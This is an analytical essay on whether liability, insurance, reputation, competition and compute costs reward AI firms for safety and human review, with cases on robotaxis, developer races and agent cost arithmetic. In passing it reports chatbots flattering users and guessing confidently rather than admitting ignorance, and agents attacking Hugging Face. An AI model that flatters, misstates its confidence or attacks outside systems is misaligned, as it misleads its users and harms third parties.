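Here is an invented example of how the premium works. An AI system makes a provable error in 4% of jobs, and the firm has promised to pay $10,000 for each error it misses. Practised staff catch 80% of the errors and unpractised staff catch 20%, so the expected payment per job is $80 for a firm with practised staff and $320 for one without.

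If an insurer covers the whole promise but can't tell which half of the firms have practised staff, it has to charge every firm $200 per job (ignoring its own costs and profit), so keeping staff in practice doesn't lower a firm's premium. If the insurer can tell the firms apart, it charges those with practised staff $80 and the others $320, so practised staff save a firm $240 per job. If an audit identifies a firm's type half of the time, the average premiums are $140 and $260, and the saving is $120.

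If keeping the staff in practice costs $100 per job, a fully insured firm will do it only if the audit works at least 42% of the time. If the firm kept part of the risk by covering half of each payment itself, practised staff would save it $120 even without an audit. Large deductibles can therefore partly replace inspections, although they are less useful for a firm with little money.

In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which a promise separates good firms from bad ones depends on effective capital, which is the firm's own capital plus the audited part of the insurer's. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a firm with $1 million of its own and $10 million of insurance has $11 million of effective capital if the audit is perfect, $6 million if it works half the time, and $1 million if there is no audit. More cover from an insurer that never audits may help compensate victims, but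 it doesn't widen the range.

An insurer could check training logs, staffing rosters and drills in which employees handle an AI failure. These would be better evidence of human oversight than a rule that somebody must approve each output. But Bauer's paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how many insurers do this. Insurers may inspect less than would be best for everyone, because they pay for audits but don't receive the benefit to clients, who learn something about a firm from whether an insurer will cover it.

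### Which failures are expensive for the firm

All of these steps affect the share of loss borne, which the firm's calculation at the beginning took as given. As a rough guide, it is

*share of loss borne = fraction claimed × fraction the law covers × fraction the firm keeps × fraction it can afford*

The third term is what remains with the firm after contracts and insurance. The numbers below are invented, for an AI provider with assets of $50 million:

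| Failure | Claimed | Law covers | Firm keeps | Can afford | Share borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of $50 overcharges | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| One $200,000 injury with a clear cause | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 54% |
| Bad advice that slowly harms many people | 10% | 50% | 60% | 100% | 3% |
| A $5 billion disaster | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

In the opening example, a firm kept its reviewer only if it bore more than a third of the loss. The provider here would keep one to prevent the injury, but not to prevent any of the other harms. The law works best on harm that is large enough to sue over, easy to trace, and small enough for the firm to pay for. Better rules of evidence would help with the slow harm, because more victims could prove their claims, but not with the disaster, where the provider has already lost everything it owns.

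The overcharges are the easiest to fix, because a regulator can act for people who would never sue over $50. A fine equal to half the total overcharge would raise the provider's share of the cost from 2% to 52%, enough to make the reviewer worth paying for.

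## Whether customers and competition reward the safer product

An AI company can lose customers over an unsafe product even if nobody sues it. A shop whose refund system pays the wrong people may switch providers without making a claim. These lost sales increase the share of the loss that the company bears, and could in principle increase it enough to make a reviewer worth paying for. But this requires that customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and that the future sales at stake are worth more to the company than the money it saves by cutting corners.

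### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality of the goods. His example was used cars. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car left is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars sell.

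The problem matters for AI products even if they don't reach that extreme. Suppose two companies sell refund systems, and one spends an extra $10 per customer on testing. If shops can't see the difference, they will pay both companies the same, and the careful one will earn $10 less per customer. Akerlof also pointed out that anyone who can identify and guarantee quality can profit from it, which gives inspectors and trusted brands a place in such a market.

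Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected that most buyers of advanced AI would be unable to judge its safety, just as airline passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but this would expose them and everyone else to the failures, some of which may be irreversible.

### When repeat business is worth protecting

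Customers may be unable to make a firm keep its promises even if they find out about every failure. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts, in which every customer immediately hears about a firm that cheated and stops buying from it. They found that firms would still cheat if competition had pushed the price down to the cost of production, because an honest firm would then have no future profits to lose. For a firm to keep its promises, customers have to pay a premium high enough that the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than what it would gain.

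Suppose a provider could save $1 million a year by dropping its safety checks, and its cost of capital is 10% a year. If customers find out after a year and all leave, the provider loses its yearly profit for good, and a yearly profit of $100,000 is worth $1 million today. It therefore keeps the checks if it makes more than $100,000 a year. Klein and Leffler's condition can be extended to slower discovery and more forgiving customers:

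*share of customers who leave × yearly profit > yearly saving × ((1 + r)^n − 1)*

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years before customers find out. The formula assumes that customers who leave never return and that the provider then restores the checks.

| Time until customers find out | Yearly profit needed if all customers leave | Yearly profit needed if a fifth leave |
|---|---|---|
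| 1 year | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 5 years | $610,000 | $3.1 million |
| 10 years | $1.6 million | $8.0 million |

Reputation therefore works poorly against slow harms, such as those from a bad retirement plan, even if customers always learn the truth eventually. It also works poorly for a company like Character.AI, which was losing money and had only the hope of future profits to protect. Klein and Leffler add that cheating is more attractive when a firm has a steady supply of new customers who haven't heard about its record, and many AI products have been gaining customers very quickly.

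Customers also have to know whom to blame for a bad product. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't identify the maker, the whole industry loses sales. A shopper who gets a wrong answer from a shop's chatbot may know the shop's name but probably doesn't know which developer trained the model.

### Four robotaxi companies

Safer robotaxi (self-driving taxi) companies should earn better reputations, because passengers notice when a car drives the wrong way and bystanders can film it.

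Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay on AI as normal technology, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses self-driving car companies as a case study. It describes Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as cautious about deployment and open about its record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers. Waymo became the leader, Cruise was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its unit. The essay argues that safety partly explains these results.

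That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample. Better driving software would make a company both safer and more successful even if passengers cared only about the fare. And in the essay's clearest example, Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because a regulator took away its licence, so passengers never got to decide whether to keep using it.

The outcome for Tesla is not yet known. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch in June 2025 and January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The public knows this because the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers of automated vehicles to report crashes.

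On September 3, 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that Texas had registered 45 of them. In 2025, Elon Musk had said that half the American population would have access to Tesla's service by the start of 2026.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles without advance government approval. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry on launch day into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, including whether the company had assumed that some safety standards did not apply. In Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, the head of the Center for Auto Safety doubts that any reasonable reading of the standards would allow the vehicle. Tesla is far behind Waymo, but its sales don't show whether passengers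 distrust it or simply can't find one of its cars.

### What Waymo's safety figures cover

Waymo's latest safety analysis, published on September 24, 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,025 that human drivers would have had. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%.

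Waymo chose the method, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. Drivers fail to report some minor crashes, so the company adjusts the human figure for injury crashes by 32%, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be more than 70%.

The IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute, also compared Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo had 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

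Critics also point out in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that the ordinary traffic used for comparison includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, so some of the difference may come from the vehicle rather than the driving software. That matters for judging the software but not much for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an old taxi. The president of the IIHS also warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

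Passengers can hardly judge from their own rides whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 260,000 miles, and its cars about once every 1.5 million. Someone who travels 1,000 miles a year by taxi would need centuries to notice the difference. Passengers can see when a car behaves strangely, but they rely on the company, researchers and the reports NHTSA requires to learn the crash rate, so even in this market reputation depends partly on regulation.

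### Passengers and permits

Waymo had several well-publicised failures in the year before California banned it from freeways. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with their stop signs out. In May 2026 it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. It also suspended freeway rides that month after cars entered construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger who thought he and his fiancée were going to die when their car sped through one of these zones with police behind it.

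There is little sign that passengers left in large numbers. In November 2025 Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in its two largest Californian markets, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). By September 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week across the country, or over two million a month. Some of this growth came from new cities, so it could hide the loss of passengers who gave up after a bad ride. Passengers may also have stayed because they reasonably judged that Waymo was still safer than the alternatives.

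Waymo returned to the freeways in July, and the incidents resumed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and late November. Three did so on November 5, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo limited its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more drove through coned-off lanes on November 9.

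Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways, calling the driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

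The DMV was protecting people who weren't Waymo's customers, particularly construction workers, and who therefore couldn't take their business elsewhere. A passenger may even arrive sooner if the car drives through a closed lane. The DMV also acted before anybody was hurt, whereas most customers would probably not react until there was a serious accident.

The ban is still expensive for Waymo. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that taking other routes could make rides longer and change their cost relative to Uber and Lyft. A permit works much like the repeat business in Klein and Leffler's model, because the company loses future profit if it breaks its promises. The same department had rewarded Waymo a year earlier by opening nearly all of Southern California to it. But a regulator can act faster and more precisely than customers can, because it can withdraw a permit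 in days and for one type of road.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It may have done so to protect its reputation or to avoid similar bans elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still calls the company the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, so the ban had not ended its commercial advantage.

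Regulation has brought the human supervisor back on freeways, where the system drives badly. While the ban lasts, Waymo can test there only with a trained specialist behind the wheel and, according to Engadget, only outside California. On city streets, however, passengers are paying for a car that is safer than most human drivers and has nobody at the wheel, so if they are rewarding safety, they are also rewarding the removal of the driver.

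Some customers seem to value a more distant kind of supervision. Waymo sells rides to teenagers in Nashville through accounts linked to a parent's. It advertises specially trained support staff and lets parents follow the trip. This gives parents some oversight of the journey without anybody supervising the driving.

### When customers reward something else

A product can also please customers because of the same feature that makes it harmful. In social media, where harm is hard to trace, TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendations, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A company that made its feed less absorbing would have risked losing users to competitors, and might have got no credit for any harm it prevented.

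Chatbots may have a similar problem with flattery. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that developers choose to train models that please users "with flattery and the appearance of competence". Major models still tell users what they want to hear much more than people do. Developers have made models better at using the web and email and at staying within their guardrails. On this view, they could also reduce flattery if they gave that goal the same priority.

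The essay doesn't show that users would pay less for a franker model, and flattery may be harder to remove than the other faults. But the commercial incentive to flatter is the one Drexler warned about in AI advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad business plan can tell almost immediately whether the answer is pleasant, but may need two years to find out whether it was right. Those two delays are the values of n in the repeat-business formula.

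A more measurable example is how often models guess. The independent firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share where the model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

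The difference matters a lot to anyone who has to check the answers. Imagine two models that each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. One guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%. The first gives 836 answers, 236 of them wrong (28%), and the second gives 616, 16 of them wrong (less than 3%). A firm could trust the second model with far less review, although a test that counted only right answers would score the two equally.

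Yet a model that guesses can do well commercially if buyers compare models only on right answers, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. Artificial Analysis also publishes scores that account for wrong guesses, which should help careful buyers. Its results suggest that a model can rank highly without guessing often, since Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's general ranking in October and rarely guessed. Competition therefore hasn't forced every developer to produce a model that guesses confidently, though such models remain on the market.

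Business buyers should be better at noticing such differences, because they can test a product on their own past cases before buying it. The purchases described so far suggest that these buyers want tight limits more than close supervision. L'Oréal's delivery agent is tightly bounded but unsupervised, and Amazon sells tools for finding agents that rely too much on people. These are only two examples, from companies that had already decided to automate the work.

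### Personal agents

Branwen argued that customers want a machine that does the job, not one that gives advice. The market for personal agents has begun to test this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

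Ten million accounts in six weeks is strong evidence that people are interested in agents, but weaker evidence that they want unsupervised ones, because setting up an account takes a few minutes and commits the user to nothing. Someone may let an agent sort their email but insist on approving every purchase. The share of purchases that users approve first, and whether they stop approving them after a few months, would be much more informative about how much supervision they want.

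Many of a personal agent's failures would also be hard for its user to notice. If it books a flight for $400 when a similar one cost $320, the user has lost $80 but may be happy to have avoided the search. Other failures affect people who never chose the agent, such as someone who receives a misleading email from it. Users will probably notice and punish an agent that buys the wrong thing, but its provider has much less reason to add checks for these less visible mistakes.

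### When developers race

Developers face commercial pressure from rivals as well as customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argued that competition could make each company spend less on safety than it would like. Testing takes time, and a company that finishes first may gain scarce staff and computing power, as well as customers who find it hard to switch.

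The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the argument works. Two equally able developers are working on similar products. Finishing first is worth $100 million and finishing second $40 million. Thorough testing costs $10 million, and a developer that tests will finish second to one that doesn't. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. Skipping the tests leads to accidents that cost the developer itself $20 million on average. Its expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

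| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 60 | 30 |
| Developer skips testing | 80 | 50 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up with $50 million each. If both had tested, each would have had $60 million. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war has the same structure but usually benefits customers. A race to cut safety is much worse because the public suffers part of the harm.

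The result depends on the prize for being first and on the cost of accidents. In the example, a developer tests if its own accident costs exceed $40 million, which is its testing cost plus half the difference in value between first and second place. If second place were worth $90 million, the threshold would fall to $15 million and both developers would test. If accidents cost each developer less than $10 million, both would prefer that neither tested, so an agreement between them would not help the public.

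Askell and colleagues qualify the first of these assumptions. They acknowledge that companies which enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. That would give companies less reason to hurry. They also present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, and expect many people at AI companies to care about more than profit. But the race might have no end, because companies could keep sacrificing safety to stay slightly ahead of each other for as long as the gaps between them remained small.

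They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race in this way, and answer that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for more of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives older examples in which safety was poor until regulation changed the incentives, including American steamboats in the nineteenth century, mines and meatpacking plants, and garment factories and aviation in the early twentieth. In the example's terms, regulation raised the cost of skipping the tests above the threshold. The essay only lists these cases, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from regulation and how much from better technology.

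These industries also had a long time to learn. A steamboat explosion killed the people nearby, and lawmakers could draw on the accident when they wrote the next law. Askell and colleagues warn that both markets and liability may work too slowly if AI improves very quickly, because a developer could gain an enormous advantage before either responded.

### The delayed release of Claude Mythos

Developers don't always release a product as soon as they can. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack into computer systems. The aim was to let them find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear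 practical gain in finding them.

On June 9, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to everyone in April, although the simplest version of the race argument predicts that it would have. It gave up two months of general sales of a model that many customers would presumably have wanted. But it may have lost less by waiting than a developer with a smaller lead would have. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the larger a leader's advantage, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. A restricted release can also be good business, since it demonstrates the model's abilities to large organisations and gives the developer a reputation for care.

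The June release is harder to interpret because its timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have needed two months to build adequate safeguards, in which case the delay served its purpose, or it may have released the model because it feared that rivals would catch up. A better test would be a model whose safeguards were clearly unfinished when a competitor released something similar.

Anthropic used automatic safeguards to limit what the public could do with the model, rather than having a person review each request. Here again, caution about a dangerous ability led to a more bounded product without close human supervision.

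### Outside assessors

Askell and colleagues recommended that companies let outsiders examine their work, partly because a developer is more willing to spend money on safety if it can see its rivals doing the same. In late 2026 two of the largest developers took a step in this direction. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR employees' reports but cannot veto the reports.

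OpenAI followed about a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements could help with both problems in this market. Assessors can see things that customers can't, so they could check AI products for customers as an honest mechanic checks a used car for a buyer. METR works inside both companies, so each might learn from METR's reports whether the other was skimping on safety. It is also encouraging that OpenAI matched a rival's safety measure so quickly, since the race argument would lead us to expect companies to copy each other's shortcuts.

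Competition was probably not the only reason. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and California sued OpenAI in the month the company announced the agreements. A developer in that position has good legal and political reasons to invite outsiders in, whether or not its customers care.

The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out the fact that examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does, much as the DMV restricted Waymo. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't take a product off the market. The report would reduce the developer's sales only if customers read it, understood it and had a safer model to buy instead.

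## What it costs to run large models and to check their work

A firm pays for computing every month, but it pays for lawsuits and lost customers only after something has gone wrong, and often not even then. If AI systems are expensive to run, a firm has a reason to give them small jobs with a predictable price, whether or not it cares about safety. But human review is expensive too, and often costs more than the computing.

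### Why an agent costs more than an answer

Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question pays for the tokens in the question and the answer. An agent calls the model again at each step of a job. The model has no other memory of the job, so each call has to include the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The firm therefore pays to process the early part of the job again at every later step.

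Suppose each step of a job adds 1,000 tokens, and the model rereads everything so far at each step. Over ten steps it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. Over 100 steps it reads about five million, so ten times as many steps cost about 92 times as much. At $0.95 per million tokens, the bill rises from 5 cents to $4.80. Developers reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has just read, and an agent can replace its early work with a summary, at the risk of losing something important. Even so, the later steps of a long job tend to cost more than the early ones.

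Failed attempts add to the cost. If an agent succeeds half the time and the firm starts again after each failure, a finished job costs, on average, twice as much as one attempt. Longer jobs also fail more often, so they need more attempts, and each attempt costs more.

### The budget shock of 2026

Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what its staff could spend, according to ITPro's *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (2026). In late June, ITPro reported that Accenture had told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. That month, a price index for AI tokens rose above $2 per million.

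Companies had caused some of this themselves. Many had encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", and some had ranked employees on leaderboards. An employee who wanted to rank highly had good reason to run an agent on work that didn't need one.

Metered pricing made it easy to overspend. Companies used to buy most business software at a fixed price per employee. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* compares AI spending to a utility meter, and a single request can incur several charges. In its example, an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot for last night's sales. Copilot gets the figures from Salesforce, finds a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow, and all three companies charge for it. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, finds that 14% of traditional software suppliers now have a separate AI charge on their bills, up from 8% a year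 ago.

More companies then set limits. Microsoft cut employees' spending on tokens in August, and Apple is lowering its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200 and plans to cut it to $100, according to Business Standard. OpenAI's median researcher, by contrast, used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The difference may be that an extra experiment is worth more to OpenAI than another set of slides is to Accenture.

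By October 25 the index had fallen to $0.95 per million tokens, less than half its June level. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the drop mostly to competition among the leading developers. Businesses used more tokens as prices fell, even as their spending on AI slowed.

A survey by Cloudera, a data software company, found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. ITPro's headline mentions only the scaling back, but the figure would also include a company that moved the same work to a cheaper model. Cloudera argues that firms need to be free to move their AI work around, and its software is meant to help them do that. Its finding that only 23% of respondents get more value from AI than it costs may be accurate, but 55% also said they had increased their investment, so companies seem to be trying to spend better rather than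 giving up.

### Cheaper models, narrower jobs or fewer checks

The best-documented response is to use cheaper models. Infosys, an Indian technology services company, starts a client's task on an inexpensive model and moves it to a stronger one only if the first can't do it. Ramp finds that more businesses than ever regularly switch between providers. But a cheap model may have to repeat a task several times, and the extra tokens can cost more than the lower price saves. Kharazian doubts that firms are giving up the best models, which he suggests have become cheap enough to use even for simple tasks.

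There is less evidence that companies are narrowing the jobs they give AI, but there is some. Accenture's rule covers which jobs staff should not give to AI at all. Ramp doesn't let its employees use the most advanced models for certain tasks that run overnight in a loop, such as preparing a daily news briefing. Ramp's rule limits unsupervised agents for purely financial reasons, but it applies only to expensive models, so employees can presumably still run these tasks on cheaper ones.

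None of these reports describes a firm that cut its human reviewers to pay for tokens, but reports about token costs would probably miss such cuts, because reviewers' salaries don't appear on the AI bill. The bill does include automated checks, and Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had ended up spending more on agents that watch other agents than on the original application. This monitoring can recover part of its cost by catching agents stuck in expensive loops. A manager with a strict token budget may still cut the automated monitor and keep an employee checking the work, simply because the employee's time comes out of a different budget.

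Some providers expect to charge for results instead of tokens. The provider, not the customer, would then pay for failed attempts, so it would have a reason to accept only jobs its system usually gets right. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a result, and the provider would gain whenever a customer accepted bad work without checking it.

### When an agent costs less than a person

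A rough calculation can show which jobs are worth giving to an agent. It depends on the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure and reports it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where people and AI agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR fits a curve to the agents' success rates at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours.

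The calculation also needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure, like radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks:

*chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)*

Gus Hamilton found that the risk probably declines during a task, so an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail. His version adds an exponent, κ:

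*chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^κ)*

When κ is 1, Hamilton's formula is the same as Ord's. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, though from limited data. The two formulas fit the existing results about equally well but give very different predictions for long tasks. For an agent with a five-hour horizon, Ord's formula predicts one success in 256 attempts at a 40-hour task, while Hamilton's predicts about one in 20 if κ is 0.7.

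The rest is arithmetic, using plausible assumptions for early 2026. An agent makes 80 model calls for each hour the task would take a person, at $0.22 a call, so computing costs $17.60 per hour of work. A person costs $150 an hour, and a reviewer needs 20% of the time the task would take a person, which adds $30. The firm reviews every attempt and starts again if it finds a failure, so

*cost of a finished task = (computing + review per attempt) ÷ chance of success*

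With a five-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, the costs are:

| | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 38% | 5% |
| Average number of attempts | 2.6 | 19.5 |
| Computing | $369 | $13,744 |
| Review | $629 | $23,427 |
| Total | $998 | $37,171 |
| A person doing the work | $1,200 | $6,000 |

The agent costs slightly less than a person for a day's work but six times as much for a week's. Even if computing were free, it would still cost more for the week, because reviewing its work alone costs nearly four times as much as having a person do the task.

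Review costs more than computing here because the reviewer earns a human wage and has to read the failed attempts as well as the successful one. On these assumptions, review is the larger cost whenever it takes more than about 12% of the time the job would take, as it almost certainly does when the work is mostly judgment. Lower token prices make review a larger share of the total cost, as Catalini and colleagues would predict.

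The formula assumes that every step costs the same, which understates the cost of long tasks because later steps usually have more text to reread. It also assumes that every failed attempt is discarded, which overstates the cost. A programmer who finds one mistake in a week's worth of code would normally fix it instead of asking for the whole thing again.

### A longer time horizon

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

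In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the newest models there is a rougher estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quotes one from Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to put their horizon at 30 to 40 hours. This table repeats the calculation for each horizon, taking 35 hours for the newest models and keeping every other assumption the same:

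| Time horizon | 8-hour task | 40-hour task | Five separate 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (Opus 4.5) | $998 | $37,200 | $5,000 |
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | $642 | $9,500 | $3,200 |
| 16 hours (limit of METR's May measurements) | $583 | $7,100 | $2,900 |
| 35 hours (estimate for the newest models) | $487 | $4,100 | $2,400 |
| A person | $1,200 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

It may therefore have become cheaper sometime in 2026 to give a week-long task to an agent than to a person. The break-even horizon for such a task is about 19.5 hours. More generally, on these assumptions, an agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 32% of the time, which happens on tasks up to about twice its horizon.

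The last column shows a financial reason for bounded tasks. If a firm can divide a week's work into five daily jobs and check each one, it pays much less, because a failure wastes only a day's work. But this saving is shrinking as horizons lengthen, from 87% with a five-hour horizon to 66% with a 12-hour one and 40% with a 35-hour one. It also depends on the work dividing cleanly, which Ngo doubted in his reply to Drexler. METR picks tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

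### How far to trust the new figures

The newer horizons are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 40-hour task costs $33,000 at the bottom of that range, far more than a person would charge, and $3,100 at the top, about half a person's price. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The human side of the comparison is also weak, because METR (2026) had measured people's times on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

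Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early growth in horizons may overstate how quickly week-long work will become affordable.

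Retrying is a more serious problem for the calculation, which treats each attempt as independent. Some tasks are beyond a given agent however many times it tries. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the firm allows three attempts per task and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the agent finishes 62.5% of all the tasks. It would finish 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. The firm also pays for three failed attempts and three reviews on each task the agent can't do.

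Real work is also messier than METR's tests, which have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents do on the company's own research, and TechRadar gives the change over the year:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

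These rates suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours, far below the figures from METR's tests. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He finds that agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after some adjustments) and 9 minutes at Google, and he estimates that the test-based figures are more than 30 times as long.

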